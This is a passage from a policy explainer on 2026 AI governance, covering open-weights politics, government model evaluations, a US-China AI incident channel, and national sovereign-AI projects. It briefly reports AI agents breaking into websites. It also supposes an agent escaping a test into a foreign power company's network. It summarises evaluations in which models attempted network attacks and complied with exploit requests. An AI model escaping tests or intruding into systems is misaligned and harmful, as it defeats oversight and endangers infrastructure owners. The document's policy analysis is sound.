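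Most of the signatories have an obvious interest in the outcome. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips to people who run their own models. Together AI and Fireworks AI host open models, and DoorDash uses them. The passage on distillation would protect Nvidia's practice of training Nemotron on text from Chinese models.

OpenAI and Google fit this pattern less well, because open models compete with their main products. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) observes that their signing left Anthropic alone in defending a business model that all three share. Both companies do publish smaller models, and Google's cloud business can host other people's. Signing was also easy, since the letter doesn't oblige anyone to publish anything. OpenAI was reportedly still lobbying against open weights after it signed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*.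 If so, its signature is weak evidence of what it wants from Congress.

Nvidia's interest doesn't make the letter wrong about cost or control. Airbnb gave the same reasons for choosing Qwen, and the investigators at Hugging Face needed a capable model without Claude's restrictions. The letter's preference for safeguards "tied to real and demonstrated harms" is weaker, because with open weights the first demonstrated harm may come from a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

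### Anthropic's case for testing every capable model

Dario Amodei replied on 27 July, in a post on Anthropic's website, that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States does and use it for military superiority or repression. Whether that government publishes the weights hardly affects this risk, in his view, because the most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret for the Chinese army.

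His other fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks that open weights make this risk worse, but that stopping American businesses from using them would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposes three measures instead:

- Stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
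- Act against distillation on an industrial scale.
- Require safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, while exempting weaker ones from start-ups and universities.

Amodei agreed with much of the letter but refused to sign because it claimed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. His main counterexample is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with common materials, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. He would use tests to settle the question for each model, and he cites research on training methods that might make open weights safer.

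Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that critics, including Sacks, accused Anthropic of lobbying to hold back cheaper Chinese competitors. All three of Amodei's measures would help his company. Chip controls and action against distillation would slow its Chinese competitors. A mandatory test would probably be harder for an open model to pass, because testers would have to assume that users will remove its safeguards.

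But a ban on Chinese models in American business would have helped Anthropic more directly, and Amodei argued against it. Anthropic's warnings have also hurt its business. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports a Financial Times analysis of public statements, which found that Anthropic used about eight times as many words on risk, regulation and restrictions as OpenAI. Critics said these warnings had helped bring about the June order that cut off Anthropic's customers. Z.ai's staff, who have the opposite interest, also concluded that open models need a lower danger threshold.

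The bigger problem with Amodei's proposal is that, until China takes part, a compulsory American test would bind Amazon but not Moonshot. He acknowledges that testing would have to be global and include China to work. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, which threaten China too.

On 4 August, the White House told companies that its framework would exempt open weights, which The Straits Times called a setback for Amodei. The letter may have helped bring this about. But some officials, including Cairncross, already wanted to promote American open models, and companies had commented on the framework in private, so the timing alone isn't enough to tell how much the letter mattered.

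### Nvidia without Jensen Huang

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, led the campaign for open weights and met lawmakers about it in July. He also lobbied to keep selling chips to China. Both positions suit a chip company because they bring it more customers. Huang had unusually direct access to Trump and accompanied him to China in May, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia live updates* (2026).

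Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's CEO on 12 November 2026 and left the board. His resignation followed reports of a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation for possible chip smuggling. American intelligence reportedly suspected her of working for China. The allegation is unproven and China rejects it, according to Eastern Eye's *The end of an era at Nvidia*. Huang denied compromising national security or company secrets, and Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe that either had been compromised, according to Engadget's *Jensen Huang is out as NVIDIA CEO*.

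Onmanorama's *Nvidia CEO and co-founder Jensen Huang steps down* (2026) suggested that his departure could have far-reaching consequences for export policy. The rule on renting chips abroad took effect a week later, and in early December the chip bills cleared their last committee obstacle. This timing doesn't show that his departure caused either event. Work on the rule must have begun well before he resigned, and Democrats had already won both chambers of Congress and promised to investigate Nvidia before the reports appeared.

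Huang's absence probably matters more for chip sales than for open models, though Nvidia's commercial interest in both hasn't changed. Republican leaders of three House committees had asked him to testify, and two Democratic senators wanted the government to preserve records of Nvidia's dealings with China, so any successor who asks for looser export rules will face suspicion. Open weights, by contrast, have the support of hundreds of other companies.

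### Are calls for safety rules a way to exclude competitors?

In September several developers asked for stronger rules. On the 12th, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company and asked governments to require the same of every frontier developer. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. Musk also wanted safety measures to catch up, while Huang and Zuckerberg played down the danger, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

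AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* describes these calls as an attempt to raise costs to a level only large companies can afford. It points out that the companies behind the White House accord of 29 September already had safety teams, outside evaluators and board oversight. If Congress turned the accord into law, they would comply on the first day, while smaller open developers would have to put all of these in place. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has also described the safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors.

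Lawmakers can reduce the cost to smaller companies by choosing who has to comply. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act already exempt most small developers from their heaviest duties, and Amodei supports a similar exemption. But an exemption would be hard to justify on safety grounds for a well-funded start-up whose open model is as capable as a large company's.

In *An open letter to Dario*, the engineer Jake Gold (2026) argues that if Amodei really wants to slow AI down, he should ask for a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. A company that had to give away each new flagship model could not earn much from it, so it would have less reason to spend billions on the next one.

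Such a law would probably slow investment, as Gold hopes. Defenders now use the months between a closed release and an equally capable open one to repair software, and the law would remove that time. Gold would still let governments see unreleased models, which might give defenders some warning. But Anthropic could no longer sell a model like Mythos 5.2 to hospitals and banks while keeping it from everyone else, unless the law treated vetted customers as separate from the public.

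Companies have also complained that the government reviews models case by case. Partly in response, Bessent has proposed an independent regulator similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers police themselves under government supervision. AI companies would have a significant say in safety reviews. They have technical knowledge that officials lack, but they would also help decide how long their competitors had to wait.

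### Money in the 2026 elections

Most of the campaign money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The table uses the totals in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | One light national framework | Stricter oversight |
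| Main backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and other safety advocates |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million raised by Public First's main organisation, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. OpenAI's position is harder to infer from donations, because Brockman gave his own money to a network that opposes strict rules while his company supported the voluntary tests. He dropped a second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. In February, Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that Meta planned to spend another $65 million on state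 elections through its own committees. Nvidia had no political committee.

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI safety law, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost. Public First did better with Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, two authors of state AI laws who won seats in the House. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, where Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

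The win rates are a poor guide to which side was more effective. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Both networks also spent mainly on primaries. An Intercept analysis from just before the election, cited in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future's advertisements were also usually about jobs or immigration, so they didn't present voters with a choice about AI.

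Donors cannot be sure that the candidates they support will share their policy positions. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that by August Public First had also advertised for him, citing his apparent opposition to federal preemption.

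Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. That makes it much easier for either network to block a bill than to pass one. But Leading the Future's main goal, a single national framework that overrides state law, also needs 60 votes. If each side can stop the other, the state laws that Bores and Wiener wrote stay in force.

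## Research and testing partnerships across borders

Governments also need help that only foreigners can provide. Many of the researchers they would like to employ grew up in rival countries, and the models that worry them may come from abroad. If one country's AI agent accidentally breaks into another's computers, officials from the first country need to explain quickly that it was an accident. The table shows the main kinds of partnership and what each involves.

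| Partnership | What the partners share | What a country gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint research | Methods, code and people | Talent, and early knowledge of foreign ideas | A rival learns the same methods |
| Joint testing | Test methods, results, sometimes access to models | Faster and more credible warnings | Leaked test questions or unrepaired flaws |
| Talks and state-led bodies | Warnings and promises | Fewer misunderstandings, more influence | Promises that nobody can check |

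### Joint research and the movement of researchers

American and Chinese researchers still write a few papers together. WIRED examined the 5,290 papers at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found that 141 of them, about 3%, had authors at institutions in both countries. The share was about the same in 2024. This count covers only formal collaboration, so it leaves out a Chinese company that builds on a published American method, or a Chinese citizen at Stanford who works with American colleagues. Closed developers publish little about how they train their best models, so joint papers seldom contain the most valuable knowledge.

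Researchers who change jobs or countries take with them skills that aren't recorded in papers. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, traced 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found in late 2025 that 87 still did. This is good evidence that established researchers stay, but it doesn't count the students who now choose not to come. China also depends less on returning researchers than it once did. A 2025 study from the Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution.

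Companies that open laboratories abroad gain ideas but also train future competitors. Microsoft opened one in Beijing in 1998. In 2015, four of its researchers published ResNet, a network design in which each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. This made it possible to train much deeper networks, and today's large language models, including American ones, use the same idea. One of the four later went to Meta and then to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The other three joined or founded Chinese companies, and Microsoft could hardly have gained the invention without training all four.

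American research-security rules are meant to limit what rivals learn this way. The strictest recent proposal, the SAFE Research Act of 2025, would have denied federal science funding to anyone who had worked with institutions tied to China or other hostile states in the previous five years, including by co-writing a paper. The House of Representatives put it in that year's defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final version. Its aim was reasonable, since public money should not fund work that helps a foreign army. But it would have penalised people for collaborations that were legal at the time, including basic research that anyone can read.

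Some measures that officials did not write as research policy also affect researchers. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 charge, initially for one year, on many new H-1B visa applications, which American laboratories use to hire foreign specialists. The directive that suspended Fable 5 applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. A laboratory that cannot let its foreign researchers use its best model loses much of the benefit of hiring them.

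China has similar conflicts. Under its proposed export controls, a scientist in Shanghai who sent a co-author in Toronto unpublished code for training a very large model could be exporting restricted technology. The draft includes an automatic licence for cross-border research that could allow such projects to continue. How much this helps will depend on what counts as research. A university project would clearly qualify, but Moonshot might also describe work with its own engineers in Singapore as research, and officials would have to decide whether that was an ordinary transfer within a company.

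### Governments that test models together

The United States and nine other governments, including Britain's, share methods for evaluating AI through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, previously called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China is not a member. The American and British institutes work together most closely. NIST, the parent agency of the American institute, CAISI, lists a joint test of a model before its release, when both institutes were still called safety institutes.

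Testing a closed model properly requires an agreement with its developer, such as those CAISI has with Google, Microsoft and xAI. If a filter around the public version blocks a request, testers cannot tell whether the model could have done what was asked. Only the developer can switch the filter off for them, and it can refuse.

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, argues that close allies should go further and make joint assessments a standing arrangement. The arrangement would include evaluation bodies outside the network, in India, Israel, the Netherlands, Poland and Taiwan. More partners could test more models, and Beijing would find it harder to dismiss the results as American protectionism, but secret test questions could leak from more places. The article also calls for the United States to "degrade" China's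 AI developers, and a testing programme with that purpose might not convince countries that use both American and Chinese models.

Politics has delayed test results more than technical work has. According to the former official, CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in 2025, but the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. If CAISI may not publish its findings, AISI might still be able to, if the two had agreed to this beforehand. Just Security estimates that $60 million a year, six times CAISI's present budget, would give it a robust testing operation.

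### The evaluation of Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model. It was AISI's first published standalone assessment of a Chinese model. The weights were not due until 27 July, and Kimi K3's hosting setup restricted the testers to a few cyber evaluations.

One of these was ExploitBench, whose 41 flaws are all in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model earns partial credit for intermediate steps, such as crashing the engine or reading its memory, and the most credit for running its own code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models scored 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on a target, so all of its credit came from the intermediate steps.

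The other was The Last Ones, the simulated company network with 32 steps. The table shows the results of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens.

| Model | Average step reached | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not reported |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable American models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone tells it to and gives it a way in. Its safeguards did not prevent it from trying. The test does not show that Kimi K3 can hack companies in general, because the simulated network had no defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off an alarm, and contained a route its builders had included on purpose.

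The single complete attack is also weak evidence of how often Kimi K3 would succeed. With one success in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from under 1% to about 45%. The estimate of the model's overall cyber skill rested on ExploitBench alone, so it was less certain than the estimates for other models. Small differences in score also deserve little weight, since CAISI had put GLM-5.2 at 21% on ExploitBench two weeks before the joint report gave it 24%.

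The comparison with American models measured capability, not danger to the public. The testers ran the American models without their outer safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot remove, whereas an attacker with Kimi K3 has roughly the same access the testers had.

The assessment still gave both governments useful evidence while American officials were discussing restrictions on Chinese models. But within three weeks, GLM-5.3 had made the assessment a poor guide to open models in general. A joint team that starts from nothing for each new model will often publish too late.

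### Testing without the developer's consent

Governments can test an open-weight model more freely once they have the weights. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a clearer example than the work on Kimi K3. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's API. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published test scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. CAISI published the report 22 days after the model's release.

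This arrangement has other advantages besides not requiring permission. Z.ai could not see the questions, so it could not train its next model on them. It also could not give the testers a better-behaved version than the one it gave the public.

GLM-5.2 trailed Claude Opus 4.8 by more on a private coding test than on a public one. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a public set of programming problems, it scored 75%, against 87% for Opus 4.8. On a private CAISI test, in which the model rewrites a program in another language, it scored 42% against 61%. CAISI judged it significantly weaker there than even the older Opus 4.6. One likely reason for the wider gap is that developers can train on public problems, deliberately or not, although the private test may have been harder for this model.

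The safeguard results show why one test is rarely enough. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose. It never refused when CAISI asked it to build attacks in ten ExploitBench tasks without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. However, CAISI measured only whether it answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct.

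CAISI left the model's own refusals in place, although anyone with the weights can remove them. Its results therefore measure how easily people can misuse the model with ordinary prompts, and a determined user could get the model to do more. The results may also differ from what customers of Z.ai's API experience, since a company that hosts a model can add its own filters.

Open release therefore helps foreign governments understand a model, even though it takes away their best chance to stop it. Beijing can examine Ergo the way Washington examined GLM-5.2. Neither government can examine the other country's closed models this way, so ByteDance's Doubao could become dangerous without any American agency having seen its weights. To learn about such a model in time, a government needs the developer's cooperation or a warning from the government that oversees the developer.

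### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has set up its own forum for cooperation on AI. On 16 July 2026, the day Moonshot launched Kimi K3, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the United Nations Charter and promotes cooperation and global governance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, but WAICO is not a UN agency.

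The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founding members of the organization (WAICO). Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos also signed. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that observers see WAICO as a rival to American-led efforts. President Xi used the occasion to promise cooperation across Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia, and to warn countries against stretching the idea of national security to put their own interests first.

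Through WAICO, China gains a headquarters at home and a group of governments to which it can offer models and propose standards without Washington's agreement. Members may get technology and a voice in rules that the richest countries would otherwise write. But WAICO's stated aims are very broad, and the ministry's announcement mentions no power to test models or inspect developers. So far, a government seems to learn little from joining about whether a Chinese model is safe. Indonesia could learn more about GLM-5.2 by reading CAISI's report or running the weights itself.

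### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two largest AI powers, China and the United States, also began to talk directly. Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and the two governments established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and promised a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

The American and Chinese accounts match closely except on the technology's name. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that calls it "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, and reports that the leaders agreed to use that term. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) still calls it artificial intelligence. The difference is trivial, but it shows that the two sides had settled little of the text in detail.

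China and the United States had not publicly defined an "incident". In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would answer a hotline in each country. The same article cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thinks a hotline could help after an episode like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, he writes, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that the attack was not deliberate.

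If an American company's agent escaped from a test and entered the network of a Chinese electricity company, Washington would want to tell Beijing that it was an accident, which computers the agent was using, and how to shut it out. Beijing would have to decide whether to believe this, since a government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident. The American company's logs would make the explanation more credible, but they might also reveal what an unreleased model can do, or a software flaw that American spies want to keep using. The two governments would need to agree in advance on what they would send, because they are unlikely to settle that during an emergency.

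The speed of a warning also depends on how quickly the company that loses control of an AI system reports it. California usually gives companies 15 days to report, which is too slow for an emergency, and the reports go to the state rather than the White House. A hotline between capitals would therefore work much better if a national rule required companies to report quickly, as the FRONTIER Act proposes.

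The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Beforehand, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the result he announced afterwards was that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved. He did not explain what makes an operation "major" or how either country could check the other, so the promise is mainly useful as a standard that each can publicly hold the other to.

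### Does cooperation give away a lead?

Trump argued against sharing in September. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, but public comparisons of models suggest a lead of only months. He may have been thinking of unreleased models or of chips. A smaller lead could support either side, because the United States would have less to lose by sharing, but a single leaked training method might be enough to close the gap.

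His rule fits joint research on training methods best, because leaks from that research would give a rival exactly what it needs to build a better model. It fits incident warnings badly, because a recipient who learns that an agent has escaped, and which addresses it is using, learns almost nothing about how to train one. Testing falls in between. Methods for running a fair test are safe to share and help everyone, but the secret questions in a test of biological weapons knowledge could be a guide to that dangerous knowledge. Bessent's exchange of "best practices" could include the methods without the questions.

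Supporters of stricter research rules are right that Chinese developers have learned a great deal from American work. But rules against joint papers would not stop those developers from reading published papers, downloading Ergo or, if Anthropic's accusations are correct, training on Claude's answers. The rules would have more effect on unpublished methods, which companies already have a strong commercial reason to protect.

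A loss of talent is a more certain result of cutting ties. American laboratories employ the researchers in Carnegie's study, and Chinese laboratories would like to hire them. A rule that drove them out of the United States would deprive American laboratories of their skills and probably give those skills to Chinese ones. Some of these researchers may also pass on secrets, so it is sensible to screen people who handle a laboratory's weights or unpublished methods, but nationality is a crude substitute for such screening.

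The loss of warnings is harder to value, because a government seldom knows which ones it missed. Chinese experts expect American developers to meet most new dangers first, so Beijing may have more to gain from an exchange now. But GLM-5.3's hacking skill surprised Z.ai before American evaluators could test the weights. Z.ai chose to announce the model before publishing it. Another company might not, and Washington would then depend on someone in China being willing and allowed to warn it.

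## Countries that build on other countries' models

Most governments have no leading AI developer of their own to test, regulate or buy from. Many are now spending to depend less on other countries' developers. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. Four in five of the newest projects pay for infrastructure, such as data centres. A government that also wants a model has four main choices, which it can combine.

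| Choice | Main cost | Control gained | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent a closed model | Fees for use | Only what the contract promises | The developer and its government can end access |
| Adapt foreign open weights | Local data, testing and servers | A permanent copy that the country can alter | Someone else decides whether there is a next version |
| Train a model from scratch | Millions of dollars or more in computing for each model, plus a research team | Knowledge of the data and methods, and the ability to make the next version | Foreign chips; the model is usually weaker |
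| Fund a regional champion | Contracts, subsidies or investment | A supplier under friendly law | The company's commercial choices, and foreign chips |

Renting gives a country the best models immediately, without chips or researchers of its own, but the country can lose access to them. This risk became obvious in June 2026, when the American order against Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide for 18 days, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. Days later, the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said France should not depend on partners capable of "cutting off access", according to Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools* (2026).

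Other suppliers took advantage of the order. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, and Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen the day after that. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its own model as free of export-control risk. Lawfare calls all three announcements responses to American policy, but that can be true only of their timing and marketing, because such models can't be trained that quickly.

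An 18-day interruption is a nuisance for an office that summarises documents, but much more serious for a hospital or a team defending a power grid. A government can reduce the danger cheaply by renting the best model and keeping a downloaded one in reserve.

### Singapore: adapting whatever is best

AI Singapore, the national AI programme, makes the Sea-Lion models for Southeast Asian languages. It had built on Meta's models, but in November 2025 it released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, as TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reported. Alibaba had trained Qwen3-32B on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. For Sea-Lion, the company added 100 billion tokens in Southeast Asian languages, while AI Singapore supplied regional datasets and ran the evaluation.

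The usual estimate of training compute, six operations per parameter per token, shows why a small country would do this:

- Original model: 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP
- Regional training: 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^9) ≈ 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP

The regional training took about one 360th of the computing used to train the original model. On H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed and rented at $2.50 an hour, it would cost roughly $34,000, compared with $12 million for the original. Neither figure includes failed runs, staff or collecting good text in Burmese or Tamil, which probably cost Singapore far more than the chips.

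Sea-Lion, a model AI Singapore adapted, ranked first among open models under 200 billion parameters on a test of Southeast Asian languages. AI Singapore ran the evaluation itself, so the ranking is better evidence that the adaptation helped than that Sea-Lion beats its rivals in ordinary use.

Singapore has built its Sea-Lion models on both American and Chinese base models. It built one on Google's Gemma 3 with the help of Google's cloud, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*. By May 2026 it had moved to a newer Chinese base, Qwen3.6-27B, according to AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* (2026). When it changes base models, Singapore can keep using its regional data, its tests and the expertise of the people who work with them.

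CNAS finds that most national model projects that disclose their starting point adapt foreign open-weight models. Three-fifths of those foreign models are American, Llama is the most used, and projects in six countries use Chinese models. Governments don't always know what they are paying for. Japan's national AI programme partly funded Rakuten's largest model, and outsiders learned that it was built on a DeepSeek model by inspecting its configuration files, according to Homeland Security Newswire.

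### South Korea: a contest for independent models

South Korea wants models built without foreign weights. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five groups of companies to compete, and planned to name the winners as the country's flagship AI firms and help spread their models through the economy and public services (Nam, 2025, *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*). SK Telecom's entry, A.X K1, has 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active for each token. SK Telecom (2025) called it the country's first model on that scale.

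The ministry enforced the sovereignty requirement strictly, eliminating Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company, in January 2026. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026) reports that the problem was the weights of Naver's encoder, the component that turns images or sound into a form a language model can use.

Whether this was sensible depends on the programme's purpose. Nobody can withdraw encoder weights that a company has already downloaded, so using them would not have put Korean services at risk of a sudden cut-off. But a company that borrows a component hasn't shown that it can make the next one. The rule suits a government that is funding companies to develop skills, and it holds back one that mainly wants the best model.

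In the second round, in August, three of the four remaining teams advanced: LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. Motif, a late entrant, narrowly lost despite a high benchmark score, because benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points. Expert ratings counted for 35 and user ratings for 25, according to Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026). The ministry published scores two days later, after critics complained of a "blind evaluation" (Money Today, *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models*, 2026).

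Officials also concluded that the gap between Korean models and the world's best was significant, and said they were considering a major restructuring of the programme, according to Money Today (2026). Computing power helps explain the gap. Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026) reports that the three teams will receive 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. A B200 does about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, all 1,000 together would need more than eight months to match the largest Chinese training runs, which used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the teams split the chips equally, each would need over two years. The companies can add their own chips, but those also come mostly from Nvidia, so South Korea depends on American hardware to produce its own model weights.

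### Switzerland: a weaker model that anyone can inspect

The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL trained the Apertus model from scratch with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025. They published the weights, data and code under a licence that allows commercial use. The wider research programme began with more than 10 million hours of chip time and has another 20 million francs from the body that runs the two universities, according to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*. Renting that much chip time at $2.50 an hour would cost about $25 million.

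The team trained the larger Apertus model, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 Nvidia chips, according to The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces Apertus as a fully open language model*. That comes to about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is nearly as much as Alibaba used for the Qwen model that Singapore adapted and below the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

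Switzerland paid the full cost of training its own model, which is well below the frontier. But it knows what data the model was trained on, whereas a country that adapts Qwen can't check what Qwen was trained on. The Swiss team used only public data and excluded text from websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, even if the text was collected before they opted out.

The Canton of Ticino used Apertus to build a translation service for confidential government documents. CNAS reports that the service translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout, a modest competitor, but the canton would otherwise have sent the documents to a commercial translation provider. Bajour, a news site in Basel, runs Apertus on local machines to search years of parliamentary transcripts for politicians who have changed their positions.

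Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, added support for images and sound and improved the model's reasoning. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models" (ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS, 2026). That makes the Swiss programme easier to sustain than the Korean one, because a translation service can succeed with an average model, while a national champion looks like a failure if it trails its foreign rivals.

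### France: relying on a company

KultureGeek's *La France renforce son accord avec Mistral pour l'IA dans les ministères* describes France's Mistral as the only European company often credited with first-rank models, though they trail American and Chinese ones. The French state is mostly Mistral's customer. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry signed an agreement that lets its services use Mistral's models on French infrastructure, according to CNA's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*. Mistral will fine-tune the models on defence data.

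The government has also tested an assistant for civil servants, under an agreement that names the Mistral Medium model (Ministère de l'économie, *Convention de délégation de gestion*, 2025). It issued 10,000 licences between December 2025 and June 2026. In surveys at the finance and justice ministries, 56% of testers said they now used tools such as ChatGPT less at work, but 57% said other AI systems met their needs better. DITP, the government's own reform agency, also timed about 30 volunteers (*Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique*, 2026). With the assistant, they summarised a document in 28 minutes instead of 33 and answered emails in 19 instead of 21, and independent markers gave their work slightly higher grades. The sample is too small to generalise from, as the agency warns.

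The survey is the best evidence here of the drawbacks of sovereignty for the people who use the tools. Many will accept a somewhat worse assistant if their employer provides it. But if the gap in quality grows, they can go back to ChatGPT on their own phones, and the state then loses control of its data as well. Unauthorised use is already common. *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations* (Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 40% of local government staff used AI tools without permission.

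In June Lecornu announced another €655 million for AI, including one assistant for all public officials. The announcement named no supplier, according to TNW's *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot*. A September agreement with Mistral covers cybersecurity, fraud and mass litigation, but it is not exclusive and is worth only €6 million over 2026 and 2027, a small sum for a company that raised €3 billion the same month. Public money contributed to that round through the Scaleup Europe Fund, which co-led it. The European Commission set up the fund so that large technology companies would not have to look for capital abroad (TNW's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (2026)).

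Antoine Valentin, an opposition deputy, complained in July that Mistral's main investors were not European (Valentin (2026), in *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*). This was debatable at the time because the Dutch company ASML had led the previous funding round, but South Korea's Samsung led the next one, and Nvidia and several American funds also own shares, according to The French Tech Journal (2026). Foreign shareholders can't switch off a model that runs in a French ministry, but they could eventually push Mistral to sell itself or stop publishing weights.

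Valentin's more important question was where the assistant would run, and whether a tool on foreign infrastructure could be called sovereign. If an American cloud company hosted it, the US government might be able to interrupt the service even though the model was French. The September agreement provides for hosting on Mistral's own servers, with the French cloud company Outscale or in the ministries' data centres, depending on how sensitive the data is. Cunéo and colleagues also want standard contract terms that would let a ministry leave a supplier and keep its data and skills. France already has some protection because, according to Euronews' *Mistral publie son dernier modèle d'IA, donnant aux sociétés plus de contrôle* (2026), Mistral published its latest model for download in October.

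### What the American AI Exports Program offers

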